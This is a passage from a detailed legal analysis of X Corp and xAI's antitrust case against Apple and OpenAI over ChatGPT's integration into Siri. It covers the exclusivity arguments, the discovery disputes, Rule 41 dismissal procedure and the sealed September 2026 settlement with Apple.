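Even these lower figures may be too high, because many Siri requests come from devices, including older iPhones, that could not use the integration. OpenAI made a similar point when it asked the court to dismiss the case, saying the plaintiffs had shown only speculative harm from an integration that covers certain features on certain iPhones, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over Apple agreement* (2025). As people replace their phones, more of them can use the integration, so the plaintiffs' estimate would become less of an overestimate.

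The plaintiffs also count Siri's requests inconsistently. They treat all 1.5 billion as chatbot prompts when calculating how much of the market the agreement closes off, but not when calculating OpenAI's share. If they included them in both calculations, ChatGPT's share would fall from 80 percent of 1.23 billion prompts to 36 percent of 2.73 billion, plus whatever Siri passes to it. The plaintiffs could reply that OpenAI's share is based on the prompts chatbots receive now, while the other figure is based on those they could receive in future. That is a fair distinction, but they would then need evidence of how many Siri requests would go to chatbots.

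If Siri had offered a choice of chatbots, ChatGPT would probably have kept many of the requests, and Gemini, Claude and Grok would have divided the rest, so these percentages don't measure what Grok lost. In the example with 150 million suitable requests a day, a 5 percent share for Grok would be 7.5 million. That could be valuable to a small chatbot, but it is only 0.5 percent of the 1.5 billion in the complaint. Damages would depend on how many requests Grok lost and what the extra users would have been worth to xAI.

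### Was the agreement exclusive?

Apple told the court on 30 September 2025 that the agreement was "expressly not exclusive" and that this undermined most of the case, according to MLex's *Apple moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over OpenAI agreement* (2025). OpenAI said material in the plaintiffs' complaint contradicted their claim of exclusivity, and that iPhone owners could freely use all of ChatGPT's competitors.

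The plaintiffs answered that Apple and OpenAI were each trying to preserve a monopoly, according to *X Defends Antitrust Case Over Apple's Deal With OpenAI* (Perlman, October 2025). OpenAI's next filing quotes their reply on exclusivity, which called the agreement's wording "legally irrelevant". They considered it enough that Apple had integrated no other chatbot and had so far turned some down, according to MLex's *OpenAI files reply in support of dismissing X Corp. US antitrust claims* (2025).

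Apple replied on 4 November that no court had ever accepted this theory. It said the agreement in every case the plaintiffs cited had required exclusivity "expressly or in practice", according to MLex's *Apple files reply supporting dismissal of X Corp. US antitrust claims* (2025). Judge Pittman did not explain his ruling that month, so his view of the argument is unknown.

Apple is right that having only one partner does not prove an exclusive agreement. A company may have one partner because it prefers that partner or has not yet added another. If Apple rejected Grok for its own reasons, the plaintiffs have a much weaker claim under Section 1, which covers only agreements.

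But the plaintiffs are also right that a contract can keep competitors out without explicitly barring them. In 2012 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the truck transmission maker Eaton in a case brought by its competitor ZF Meritor. Eaton had given truck makers rebates if they bought between 70 and 97.5 percent of their transmissions from it. They could legally buy from someone else, but doing so would have been very expensive. To use this precedent, X Corp and xAI would need to find something similar in the agreement with OpenAI, such as a payment or better terms that Apple would lose by adding another chatbot. A message from OpenAI asking Apple to keep Grok out would also be strong evidence. Evidence only that Apple had turned down other chatbots would be much weaker.

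Even exclusive agreements are usually lawful. They violate antitrust law only if they close off a substantial share of the market to competitors. The Supreme Court set out this main test in 1961, in a case about a Florida power company that had agreed to buy all the coal for a new power station from one supplier for 20 years. The Court upheld the contract because the coal came to less than 1 percent of the relevant market. Courts also consider how long an agreement lasts, whether competitors have other ways to reach customers and what benefits it brings.

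Courts have not settled on a single threshold for a substantial share. In the Microsoft case, the appeals court said that a plaintiff usually needs to show roughly 40 or 50 percent under Section 1, but that a monopolist's exclusive contracts can violate Section 2 at a lower share. The complaint's 55 percent would be enough under either section. But based on the complaint's total for chatbot prompts, the share would reach 40 percent only if more than half of all Siri requests were suitable for a chatbot. I doubt the plaintiffs could show that, so Section 2 looks like their better option.

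The length of the agreement also matters, but the term written in the contract is not decisive. Dentsply, a maker of artificial teeth, lost a case in 2005 over its policy of forbidding dealers to take on competing brands, even though the dealers could leave at any time. They stayed because Dentsply's teeth were too popular to give up. In Apple's case, ChatGPT was still the only chatbot built into Siri 21 months after the integration came out, a long time in AI, where companies may release several generations of models in two years. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the agreement was the reason no other chatbot had been added.

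Apple and OpenAI have a good argument that chatbots can reach customers in other ways, since anyone with an iPhone can install Grok in under a minute. Microsoft made much the same argument about web browsers, since people could download Netscape, the main competitor to its browser, or get it on a disc in the post. The court still ruled against Microsoft because the company had closed off the most efficient ways of distributing a browser. But installing an app today is much easier than downloading a browser over a 1990s phone line, which was slow and often failed. The plaintiffs need to show that people who would have used Grok through Siri did not use the app instead. They could compare how often people use ChatGPT before and after turning on the extension, or study similar phones on which another chatbot is built in.

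The court would also have to consider the agreement's benefits. Siri could answer harder questions with ChatGPT, and Apple could release the feature sooner by working with one company first. Each new partner requires engineering, privacy terms and testing, which is a good reason to start with one chatbot. That reason becomes less convincing the longer Apple goes without adding a second, unless the work turns out to be harder than it looks.

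### Apple's other AI partners

Apple had talked about other partners before the plaintiffs sued. When Apple told the court that it intended to add more chatbots, MacRumors linked this to reports that Apple was working to bring Gemini to Siri. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had discussed that possibility earlier in 2025.

In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multiyear agreement under which Apple would base its next AI models on Gemini. These models would power a new version of Siri and other features. Apple said they would continue to run on its own devices and servers.

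Apple's agreement with Google is good evidence that the agreement with OpenAI did not stop Apple from working with OpenAI's largest competitor. But it does not give Gemini the position that ChatGPT has, because users talk to Siri and never choose Gemini or connect a Google account. If Apple keeps the requests on its own systems, Google also gets little of the data that the plaintiffs say chatbots need. The plaintiffs could therefore accept everything Apple said about the Google agreement and still maintain that ChatGPT was the only outside chatbot receiving prompts from Siri.

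A more capable Siri may weaken X Corp and xAI's theory of harm, because it can answer more questions itself and needs to pass fewer of them to ChatGPT. The new Siri app, for example, already opens with Apple's own assistant. The share of requests that depends on the agreement with OpenAI could therefore fall even if Apple never adds another chatbot.

Apple has been slower to let other chatbots into Siri. Before its annual developers' conference in June 2026, there were rumours that it would announce Siri Extensions, which would let several chatbots join ChatGPT in Siri. Pritchard (2026), in *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance*, noted that Apple did not show the feature. Apple had announced the integration of ChatGPT about two years earlier.

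The hidden code that would let Claude appear in Siri suggests Apple was preparing to go further. MacRumors reported that the new Siri appeared to support outside models at a surprisingly deep level. AppleInsider's *Siri AI is built to be replaceable by Claude or ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the test versions of iOS 27 and macOS were already set up to let users replace Apple's assistant. That would be a bigger change than adding Claude beside ChatGPT, because another company's chatbot could then answer requests that only Siri handles now. Neither report establishes when Apple would release the feature or whether it would include Grok.

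If Apple does open Siri to other chatbots, OpenAI can say that the agreement never prevented it, and the plaintiffs can answer that Apple did so only because they sued. Both explanations could be partly true. The best evidence would be Apple's internal plans from before the lawsuit was filed in August 2025. Documents showing that Apple had already scheduled other chatbots would help OpenAI considerably.

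Opening Siri to Grok would not end a claim for past losses. If the plaintiffs proved that an unlawful agreement had kept Grok out since December 2024, they could seek damages for the period until Apple let it in. Their experts might also use the later opening to estimate those losses. If Grok gained many users as soon as it appeared in Siri, this would suggest that it had lost some before, but if hardly anyone chose it, OpenAI could argue that the exclusion had done very little harm.

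An injunction, by contrast, deals with future harm, so the plaintiffs would have to show that they still faced a threat of loss. That would be difficult if iPhone owners could choose Grok in Siri as easily as ChatGPT. A court does not have to drop the matter just because a company has changed its behaviour, since the company could change it back once the case is over. And as long as Apple's plans exist only as hidden code, the plaintiffs can still say that Grok is shut out. Apple's departure from the case is a separate difficulty, because Apple controls Siri and an order against OpenAI alone could not make Apple add another chatbot.

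## What had the court decided before the settlement?

In the year before the settlement, the court kept the case in Fort Worth, let all the claims go forward and ruled on many disputes over evidence. None of its known rulings from that period determined whether Apple or OpenAI had broken the law.

### Why the case stayed in Fort Worth

Judge Pittman first asked why the case was in Fort Worth, since none of the companies has its headquarters there. On 1 October 2025 he told the plaintiffs to explain the connection and gave Apple and OpenAI until 9 October to request a transfer. When considering a transfer, federal judges look at factors such as where the witnesses and documents are, how busy each court is, and which community has a stake in the outcome. X Corp and xAI stressed how quickly the Fort Worth court works, according to Law360's list of its stories on the case, *X Corp. et al v. Apple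 Inc. et al*.

Apple said the case had no factual link to Fort Worth but that a transfer would be inappropriate at that stage. OpenAI argued that the case belonged in Northern California but never filed a motion to move it there. Pittman, of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, kept the case in his *Order* of 16 October, though he wrote that it had "at best minimal connections" to the area. One of the plaintiffs' best points was that Apple sells iPhones in the area and OpenAI offers ChatGPT nationwide, which he noted would justify suing in any federal district in the country.

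The judge considered it important that neither defendant had asked for a transfer. He also felt bound by the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court above him, which had made transfers very hard to order. In 2024 it blocked his attempt to send a lawsuit over credit card late fees to Washington. He repeated his line from that case that venue "is not a continental breakfast" and urged the companies to move their headquarters to Fort Worth, linking to the city's business services in a footnote.

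Pittman ruled reluctantly, and only on where the case would be heard, so this ruling is not good evidence that he favoured the plaintiffs. The location still mattered, because it gave the plaintiffs the fast court they wanted and meant that any appeal would go to the Fifth Circuit instead of the appeals court for California.

The same day, he put the case on a four-week trial docket starting on 19 October 2026 and told the parties to finish discovery, including expert witnesses, by 22 May, according to MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements set for Oct 2026* (2025). The judge may call any case on such a docket for trial during those weeks, so the trial would not necessarily have started on the 19th or lasted four weeks. Fourteen months from complaint to trial is still fast for a large antitrust case. In the Justice Department's suit, the two sides were still arguing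 over documents after two and a half years.

### The refusal to dismiss

On 13 November 2025 Pittman rejected both motions to dismiss the case. Apple and OpenAI had denied that their agreement was exclusive. They had also argued that the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged harm to competition and lacked legal standing, according to iClarified's *Judge Allows Elon Musk's Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple and OpenAI to Proceed* (2025). Pittman did not address any of these arguments in his ruling, two short paragraphs that appear in 9to5Mac's *Apple and OpenAI fail to dismiss Elon Musk's antitrust lawsuit*. He said the issues were better suited to summary judgment and warned against reading the order as a judgment "(or pre-judgment)" on the merits.

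That warning reflects the limits of this stage. Like Judge Neals in the Justice Department's suit, Pittman had to take the factual allegations as true and decide only whether they plausibly amounted to a violation. The plaintiffs could therefore allege that the agreement closed off up to 55 percent of chatbot prompts without yet having to prove it. At summary judgment they would need evidence for that figure, and the defendants could present their own evidence. Pittman said he would consider factual disputes later in the case, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now* (2025).

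Pittman's refusal to dismiss is unusually uninformative, even for a ruling of this kind. Neals gave detailed reasons for his refusal, but Pittman did not say whether he found the super-app theory plausible, whether an agreement with no exclusivity clause can violate Section 1, or whether Grok's lost users amount to an antitrust injury. He may have thought the complaint was strong, or he may have had doubts and preferred to test them against evidence.

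His mention of summary judgment fits the second explanation slightly better. X Corp. and xAI had demanded a jury trial in their *Complaint* (2025), but a defendant that wins summary judgment on every claim does not face a jury. Law360 read the order as suggesting that a ruling without a jury trial might be the best way to resolve the suit.

Because Pittman denied both motions in full, every claim against both companies survived. Defendants usually cannot appeal such a ruling until the case is over, so Apple and OpenAI faced the full cost of discovery, and their competitor's lawyers would go through their internal documents.

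### OpenAI's source code

The parties fought over discovery almost constantly. Pittman sent many of the disputes to Hal Ray, a magistrate judge. Magistrate judges handle much of the work before trial, and a party can ask the district judge to overturn their orders. By late January 2026, less than five months into the case, the docket had more than 135 entries, and Ray complained of "countless discovery disputes".

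One of these was over OpenAI's source code, the instructions that its programmers write. The plaintiffs said they needed it to find out whether Apple could have built Grok into the iPhone, and whether several chatbots could have worked side by side on it. This matters because if Grok could not have worked inside Siri for technical reasons, xAI did not lose any users there because of the agreement with OpenAI.

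OpenAI replied that it had already handed over the technical details of its APIs, the interfaces that other companies' software uses to send requests to ChatGPT and receive answers. An engineer connecting a second chatbot would mostly need to know how that exchange works, not how OpenAI wrote the underlying software. OpenAI also offered two compromises, but the plaintiffs accepted neither. Under the first, both sides would promise not to use source code as evidence. Under the second, OpenAI would give up any argument that its source code made integration technically infeasible.

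On 22 January, Ray refused the request in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026). He found that the code had no clear bearing on whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok or conspired with OpenAI. Even if it were relevant, he said, the plaintiffs would first have to look for the same information in less sensitive places, and they had not. His decision seems right, especially since xAI makes a competing chatbot and OpenAI's second offer would have removed much of the need for the code. Ray did not decide whether Apple could have integrated Grok, and told the plaintiffs they still had ample opportunity to gather evidence on that question.

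The plaintiffs also wanted OpenAI to search the files of Jan Leike, who left for Anthropic in 2024. Leike had been OpenAI's head of alignment, which is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The court refused the request in early February because he had played no part in the work with Apple and because of when he left, according to 9to5Mac's *xAI accused of destroying evidence in antitrust case against Apple and OpenAI*. By then OpenAI had made a much more serious complaint about the plaintiffs' own files.

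### xAI's disappearing messages

On 2 February OpenAI accused xAI of systematically destroying evidence. Its main witness was xAI's former chief financial officer, now at OpenAI. He said that xAI's senior leaders discussed business almost exclusively on Signal, an app that can delete messages automatically. One of xAI's investors, a close friend of Musk, told him to do the same as soon as he joined. Musk later directed employees to use XChat, X's messaging service, which can also delete messages. According to the former executive, messages with more sensitive information disappeared sooner.

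Companies are generally free to delete old messages, but deletion becomes misconduct, known as spoliation, if a company should have known that the messages might matter in a lawsuit. OpenAI argued that the duty to keep messages began on 10 June 2024, when it announced the agreement with Apple and Musk threatened to ban Apple devices at his companies. That date looks too early, because a threat to ban devices is not a threat to sue. OpenAI has a better argument that the duty applied by the summer of 2025. The former executive left on 25 July, only a month before the plaintiffs filed a complaint that they had presumably been preparing for some time.

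OpenAI also pointed out that Musk and xAI were already suing it in another case, which gave them a separate duty to preserve evidence. The former executive did not recall anyone at xAI telling him to keep documents for that case. If he is right, xAI was at least careless. OpenAI relied on the executive's impression of Musk's motives and on Musk's history in other courts to argue that xAI deleted messages to hide them. In 2022, a Delaware judge concluded that Musk's side had probably let relevant Signal messages auto-delete during the lawsuit over his purchase of Twitter.

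OpenAI asked the court to order the plaintiffs to stop using disappearing messages for business, to appoint a neutral expert to find out what they had lost, and then to consider penalties. Under the federal rules, a judge who finds that a party deleted evidence to keep it from its opponent can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable to that party, or dismiss the case. Dismissal would have ended the suit without a ruling on the integration agreement.

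According to OpenAI, the plaintiffs had already given a partial answer. In November 2025, OpenAI formally asked them to admit that their executives and employees had used disappearing messages to discuss matters relevant to the case. They first objected that the question was irrelevant, then denied the claim on 31 December, saying they were not currently aware of any such messages. This denial is weak because a search limited to surviving messages would not find deleted ones. OpenAI wanted the court to treat the denial as an admission.

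9to5Mac reported in February that the court had not yet ruled on OpenAI's motion and that neither company had commented publicly. It is unclear how the plaintiffs answered the motion in court, or whether the court ever decided it. Law360 lists no decision up to mid-May, but it doesn't list the motion either, so this is only weak evidence that the motion was still undecided. By May the plaintiffs were handing over text and XChat messages, so at least some had survived.

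### Musk's emails and Apple's executives

In April 2026 X Corp in turn accused OpenAI of having "persistently evaded" its requests for documents, Law360 reported. Depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial, were due to start that month. The plaintiffs and OpenAI resolved most of their differences before a hearing on 13 May. Ray ruled on the remaining requests the same day in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026).

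The plaintiffs wanted Apple to search the files of its chief executive, Tim Cook, and its head of software, Craig Federighi. A company can generally choose whose files it searches, so the plaintiffs had to show that each man was likely to have relevant evidence that Apple had not already produced. Ray agreed about Federighi, who was probably a key decision-maker on Apple's software. He refused to include Cook because the plaintiffs had not explained what Cook's files would add to Federighi's.

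This did not decide whether the plaintiffs could depose Cook, since someone can be a witness without being a custodian. Apple had asked the court in April to protect him and another senior executive from being deposed, according to Law360.

Ray also granted part of the plaintiffs' request for documents about Apple's agreement with Google. The plaintiffs argued that OpenAI was using that agreement in its defence, so they should see how Apple and Google had negotiated it and whether other companies had competed for it. Ray found this too broad and ordered Apple to produce only the related documents that mention possible exclusivity clauses for the AI provider on its products. If Apple had discussed exclusivity with Google, the plaintiffs could ask whether it had done the same with OpenAI. Documents in which Apple insisted on remaining free to use other AI providers would help both defendants.

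A less prominent part of the order may have hurt the plaintiffs more. They had asked Apple to search another employee's files for documents on its smartphone plans, iPhone sales and market share. Ray refused because he considered the case to be about building OpenAI's software into Apple Intelligence, not about competition between smartphones in general. His view is hard to reconcile with the complaint, because the monopolization claim against Apple depends on its power in the smartphone market. The plaintiffs could still use public sales figures and expert witnesses, but they lost a chance to learn more about why Apple's staff thought customers stay with the iPhone. The monopolization claim survived because Ray was deciding only which documents Apple had to produce.

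The plaintiffs also argued that Apple had advertised the safety of OpenAI's products while its own rules limited employees' use of them. Ray was unconvinced, reasoning that OpenAI's products could be the safest available and Apple could still think it wise to restrict them. Apple had to hand over the rules, but not every document about them.

Ray granted OpenAI's request for relevant messages in Musk's Tesla and SpaceX email accounts. The plaintiffs' lawyers had said they could not obtain these messages because they did not represent Tesla or SpaceX, according to 9to5Mac's *Court orders Elon Musk to turn over Tesla and SpaceX emails*. Ray held that Musk controlled his accounts at both companies and gave the plaintiffs until 3 June to produce the emails.

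The plaintiffs asked Pittman to overturn that decision. He refused on 2 June, noting that xAI's chief financial officer had sent financial updates about xAI to Musk's SpaceX address. Pittman considered that enough by itself to make the emails discoverable. This was sensible, because otherwise an executive could keep a company's business out of a lawsuit just by using another company's email account. The ruling does not describe what the emails contain, and they may turn out to be of little use to OpenAI.

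Apple and OpenAI also complained in late May that X Corp would not schedule the required number of depositions, as Brewer (2026) reported in *Apple, OpenAI Say X Is Refusing To Allow Some Depositions*. On 29 May the court ordered X Corp to offer 20 employees for extra depositions. The court had already allowed X Corp more depositions, and it decided that the defendants should get the same treatment, according to Eslinger (2026) in *'Sauce For The Goose'*.

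### How close was the case to trial?

The plaintiffs had probably not amended their complaint. Ray was still quoting the original in May 2026, which he would have had little reason to do if an amended one had replaced it. The plaintiffs could have amended it over the summer, but judges are usually reluctant to allow new claims so late in discovery.

There is also no sign that anyone filed a motion for summary judgment before the settlement, although Pittman had pointed the parties towards one in November. Apple and OpenAI had good reason to wait, because plaintiffs can easily answer an early motion by saying they need more time to collect evidence. Discovery was also taking longer than planned, and by May the court had moved the deadline from 22 May to 31 July.

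The extension made the original trial date much harder to keep, because it cut the time between the end of discovery and 19 October from about 21 weeks to 11. In that time the parties would have had to argue any summary judgment motions and prepare for a jury, and Pittman would have had to decide the motions. He may have moved the trial when he extended discovery or later in the summer, so it is unclear whether the October date still stood on 14 September. If it did, X Corp and xAI moved to drop Apple five weeks before the trial could have begun.

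## What was filed in September 2026, and who has seen the settlement?

X Corp, xAI and Apple know the terms of the settlement. Judge Pittman does too, because he ordered the three companies to give him a copy after OpenAI demanded to see it. He then refused OpenAI's request, finding that the settlement was not relevant to the remaining claims. This all happened between Monday 14 and Thursday 17 September 2026.

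### The motion to drop Apple

On the Monday, X Corp and xAI asked Pittman to dismiss their claims against Apple with prejudice, which bars them from bringing the same claims again. Apple did not oppose the motion. Pittman granted it that day and left the claims against OpenAI in place, as Katz (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*.

The lawyers wrote in the motion that "Plaintiffs have resolved their claims in this Action against Defendant Apple Inc.," but disclosed no terms. A plaintiff who doubts the evidence will often ask for a dismissal without prejudice, which leaves room to sue again. X Corp and xAI instead asked for a dismissal with prejudice, ten months after Pittman had let all their claims go ahead. That Monday, this was the best sign that they had received something in return, though it did not prove that they had.

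A dismissal with prejudice protects Apple from another suit by X Corp and xAI over its past conduct, but not necessarily over its later conduct. In 1943 a group of companies that rented out film posters settled an antitrust suit against a larger supplier, National Screen Service, and agreed to a dismissal with prejudice. They sued again in 1949, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1955 that the dismissal did not bar claims over later conduct. X Corp and xAI could sue Apple again if, for example, it opened Siri to several chatbots next year and unlawfully kept Grok out.

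The settlement may prevent that. Companies that settle usually sign a release, which is a promise not to sue over listed subjects, and it can cover more than the dismissal does. Only someone who has read the settlement knows how much protection Apple obtained.

### How Rule 41 works

Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs how a plaintiff can voluntarily end a case. Early in a lawsuit, the plaintiff can drop the case without anyone's consent, because the defendant has spent little on it. Later, either all parties or the judge must agree, because a defendant who has paid for a year of discovery may prefer to fight for a ruling.

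| Route | When the plaintiff can use it | Who must agree | Could X Corp and xAI have used it in September 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, Rule 41(a)(1)(A)(i) | Before the defendant serves an answer or a motion for summary judgment | Nobody | Almost certainly not |
| Stipulation, Rule 41(a)(1)(A)(ii) | At any time | Every party that has appeared in the case | Only with OpenAI's signature |
| Court order, Rule 41(a)(2) | At any time | The judge, who can set conditions | Yes |

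A dismissal by any of the three routes is normally without prejudice unless the document says otherwise, so X Corp and xAI had to ask specifically for a dismissal with prejudice.

They almost certainly used Rule 41(a)(2), since they filed a motion and waited for Pittman to grant it. It was probably too late to dismiss the case by notice, because Apple's answer to the complaint was due two weeks after Pittman refused to dismiss the case in November 2025. A stipulation would have let OpenAI refuse to sign until it saw the settlement. The rule requires the signature of every party that has appeared, and a federal appeals court in Atlanta held in 2023 that this includes defendants who are staying in the case.

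A judge's approval does not by itself prove whether the parties used a stipulation or a motion to dismiss the case. The *Stipulated Dismissal With Prejudice* (2016), from an unrelated case against Apple in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, is stamped "Granted", although a stipulation takes effect without the judge. But Apple joined the plaintiff in that dismissal, while in Fort Worth it simply did not oppose a motion by X Corp and xAI.

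Under the Fifth Circuit's precedents, judges normally grant a motion of this kind unless it would cause another party "plain legal prejudice", such as the loss of a defence. A dismissal with prejudice rarely harms the dismissed defendant, and OpenAI would have struggled to show that facing the plaintiffs alone took away any of its legal rights. Pittman's quick ruling is therefore weak evidence of what he thought of the claims against Apple.

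He also had no duty to decide whether the settlement was fair. Judges must review class action settlements because the lawyers bargain for people who take no part in the talks, but two large companies can usually settle on any lawful terms. If the Justice Department settles its own antitrust suit against Apple with a court-approved decree, however, federal law requires it to publish the proposed terms, invite public comments and persuade the judge that the decree is in the public interest. Apple may therefore be able to keep its terms with Musk's companies secret permanently, but it probably could not keep such a settlement with the government secret.

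It is unclear who pays the costs of the dismissed claims. In federal court, "costs" means expenses such as transcripts and copying, and the loser normally pays the winner's. The Fifth Circuit treats a defendant as the winner when the claims against it are dismissed with prejudice, so Apple could have asked for its costs unless it had agreed not to.

Apple probably agreed to pay its own costs and lawyers' fees, as each side did in the 2016 case. It accepted the same arrangement when it ended a patent dispute with Headwater Research, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Headwater Resolve Remote Notification Tech Patent Suits* (2025). Lawyers' fees are by far the larger expense in a case like this one. US antitrust law lets a winning plaintiff recover these fees, but not a winning defendant, so without a special agreement Apple would have paid its own lawyers even if it had won at trial.

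### OpenAI's emergency motion

Katz reported that OpenAI was already seeking access to the agreement on the Monday. The next day, OpenAI filed an emergency motion for the details, arguing that the terms might undermine the allegations against it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*.

OpenAI had not read the settlement, so it could argue only about what it might contain. Some possible terms would have been very useful to OpenAI's defense. If the plaintiffs had acknowledged that Apple was always free to add other chatbots, they would have struggled to argue to a jury that the integration agreement was exclusive. If Apple had promised Grok a place in Siri, OpenAI could have asked how its own agreement with Apple was keeping Grok out.

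The timing explains why OpenAI called its motion an emergency. Discovery was due to end on 31 July, so OpenAI probably needed Pittman's permission to demand new documents. A party also normally has 30 days to answer a document request. If the case was still on the trial docket for 19 October, an ordinary request made on 15 September could have gone unanswered until four days before a possible trial.

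Defendants who remain in a case often want to see a former co-defendant's settlement, partly because it may give witnesses a motive to favour the plaintiff. Apple's employees are likely to be important witnesses even though Apple has left the case, because Apple decided which chatbot to build into Siri. If Apple stood to gain from a verdict against OpenAI, the jury should know that when it hears Apple's employees testify.

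Texas courts have dealt with an extreme version of this problem, the "Mary Carter agreement", named after a paint company in a Florida case. A defendant settles but stays in the trial, and gets some of its money back if the plaintiff wins enough from the other defendants. The jury sees the two as opponents, though they want the same result. The Texas Supreme Court declared these agreements void in 1992, in a medical malpractice case. Apple did not stay in the case, and there is no evidence that its settlement depends on the result against OpenAI, but OpenAI could not rule out such a condition without reading the terms.

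A settlement can also include a promise to help the plaintiff. This could help here because a court in Fort Worth generally cannot force someone who lives and works in California to testify at a trial in Texas. The plaintiffs could use a recorded deposition instead, but lawyers usually prefer a cooperative witness who appears in person. If Apple had promised to send its engineers or managers, OpenAI would want to know before preparing its questions for them.

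The remaining defendant may also want to know the size of any settlement payment, because if the plaintiff wins, a court can deduct that payment from the damages the defendant owes.

### When courts order disclosure

Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars parties from using a settlement to prove or disprove a disputed claim. At trial, OpenAI could not have told the jury that X Corp and xAI settled with Apple because their case was weak, and the plaintiffs could not have presented a payment from Apple as an admission of guilt. The rule does allow settlements as evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a witness is biased.

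Parties can obtain more information in discovery than a jury may hear. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party can obtain information that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case, unless it is privileged. A document is not privileged just because two companies have called it confidential.

Courts disagree about how freely to apply this to settlements. A federal appeals court in Cincinnati ruled in 2003 that settlement negotiations are privileged, but in 2012 the appeals court that hears patent cases declined to recognise such a privilege. Both rulings concerned negotiations, and a signed agreement generally has less protection.

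A closer precedent for OpenAI's request is Bottaro v. Hatton Associates, which a federal court in New York decided in 1982. Some of the defendants wanted to see the agreement that the plaintiffs had made with another defendant. The court refused because those defendants had not specifically shown that the agreement was likely to lead to evidence they could use. Other courts have rejected this stricter test and asked only whether the agreement is relevant. OpenAI would have had difficulty meeting the stricter test because it had to guess at the terms of Apple's settlement.

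### The judge reads the settlement

Pittman ordered Musk's companies and Apple to provide a copy of the settlement for in-camera review, a private reading by the judge, according to Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*. He did not give it straight to OpenAI.

The order for a copy probably dates from 15 or 16 September. AppleInsider's *Musk doesn't get to just walk away from his Apple lawsuit* (2026) reported on the 16th that the judge was demanding an explanation. If that article refers to an earlier request, the order could have come a day later.

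The headline also makes the dismissal sound less certain than it was. Pittman had already granted it on the Monday. A federal judge can revise most rulings until the whole case is over, but there is no sign that Pittman considered bringing Apple back while he was dealing with OpenAI's request for a document.

In-camera review is quick and protects the companies' secrets, which matters because OpenAI, the party asking to see the settlement, is Apple's business partner and xAI's competitor. But only the judge decides what might be relevant, and OpenAI's lawyers know their defence much better than he does. They might notice that a harmless-looking clause contradicts something the plaintiffs said in an earlier filing or deposition. Courts often let a party's outside lawyers read a document on condition that they do not share it with their client. That would have been a reasonable option here,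 though it would have taken longer and created some risk of a leak.

Pittman ruled that OpenAI could not see the settlement because it was not relevant to the case against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. He almost certainly ruled on 17 September, the date given in DoNews' *美法官驳回OpenAI动议，苹果无需公开与SpaceXAI和解协议* (2026), a short Chinese news item that attributes the ruling to the in-camera review. AppleInsider reported the refusal the next day.

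DoNews is a weak source by itself. A language model wrote the item, according to its disclaimer, and the item names the lawsuit as if OpenAI were suing SpaceXAI. But the time of publication supports the date it gives. The item appeared at 10:50 a.m. Beijing time on 18 September, when it was still the evening of 17 September in Fort Worth.

OpenAI lost its emergency motion within about two days. For comparison, the plaintiffs waited 17 days in January for a decision on OpenAI's source code, according to the order of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas.

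Magistrate Judge Ray refused that request, accepting that the code "certainly would be of great interest to Plaintiffs", as quoted by 9to5Mac, but finding that this was not enough under Rule 26. The distinction between interest and relevance helped OpenAI in January but worked against it in September.

The ruling is also some evidence of what the settlement contains. It probably has no statement about whether the integration agreement was exclusive, and no promise by Apple to testify against OpenAI. Pittman had the document, and the standard for relevance in discovery is fairly low, so he would have had good reason to find either term relevant. The ruling is weaker evidence about other terms. Pittman could have considered a payment irrelevant for now because it would matter only after a verdict, and he might have seen a business deal between Apple and Musk's companies as a separate matter.

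OpenAI may be able to ask again if circumstances change. For instance, if an Apple executive agrees to testify for the plaintiffs, OpenAI could renew its argument about bias and try to question the witness about the settlement. An immediate appeal would be much harder, because federal appeals courts rarely review discovery rulings before a case ends and give trial judges a lot of latitude on them.

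### "Resolved", "withdrawn" or "settled"?

On the first day, "resolved" was the most accurate word because the plaintiffs had used it themselves. The word is commonly used for settlements. In the Headwater dispute, Apple and its opponent told two courts that they had resolved the matter and also said explicitly that they had settled. X Corp and xAI said only that the matter was resolved, so Claims Journal, carrying the first Reuters report, noted that the motion did not state whether there was a settlement.

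That report said the companies had resolved their "lawsuit", which was too broad because the claims against OpenAI continued. A later Reuters version, printed in Deccan Chronicle as *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026), corrected this to "their claims against Apple", but the newspaper's headline kept the old wording. *Elon Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI just moved to dismiss their lawsuit* (Bonk, 2026) described the procedure correctly, but its headline could also suggest that the whole lawsuit was ending. AppleInsider described an App Store dispute with Apple and a simultaneous dispute with OpenAI, but both were part of a single case.

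"Withdrew" is more misleading because it suggests that the plaintiffs gave up without getting anything. They may have, but the motion doesn't show that. Kitson (2026) used the word on 15 September in *Musk withdraws lawsuit against Apple over OpenAI deal*, but also said that the dispute with Apple had been settled. The headline, like much of the coverage, names Musk rather than his companies, which are the plaintiffs.

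By the end of the week, "settled" was clearly correct. Pittman had ordered the companies to give him a copy of their settlement and then ruled on its relevance, so a written agreement must have existed. It is less clear when they made it. Law360 wrote that SpaceXAI had "inked" the deal that week, but the companies may have agreed on the terms earlier and filed the motion once the paperwork was ready.

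The companies said very little in public. Musk's companies, Apple and OpenAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment on the Monday, and Constantin wrote that day that nobody had said what was agreed. Court filings show that Apple did not object to the dismissal and that OpenAI told the judge the settlement might weaken the case against it.

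## Why did the plaintiffs and Apple settle?

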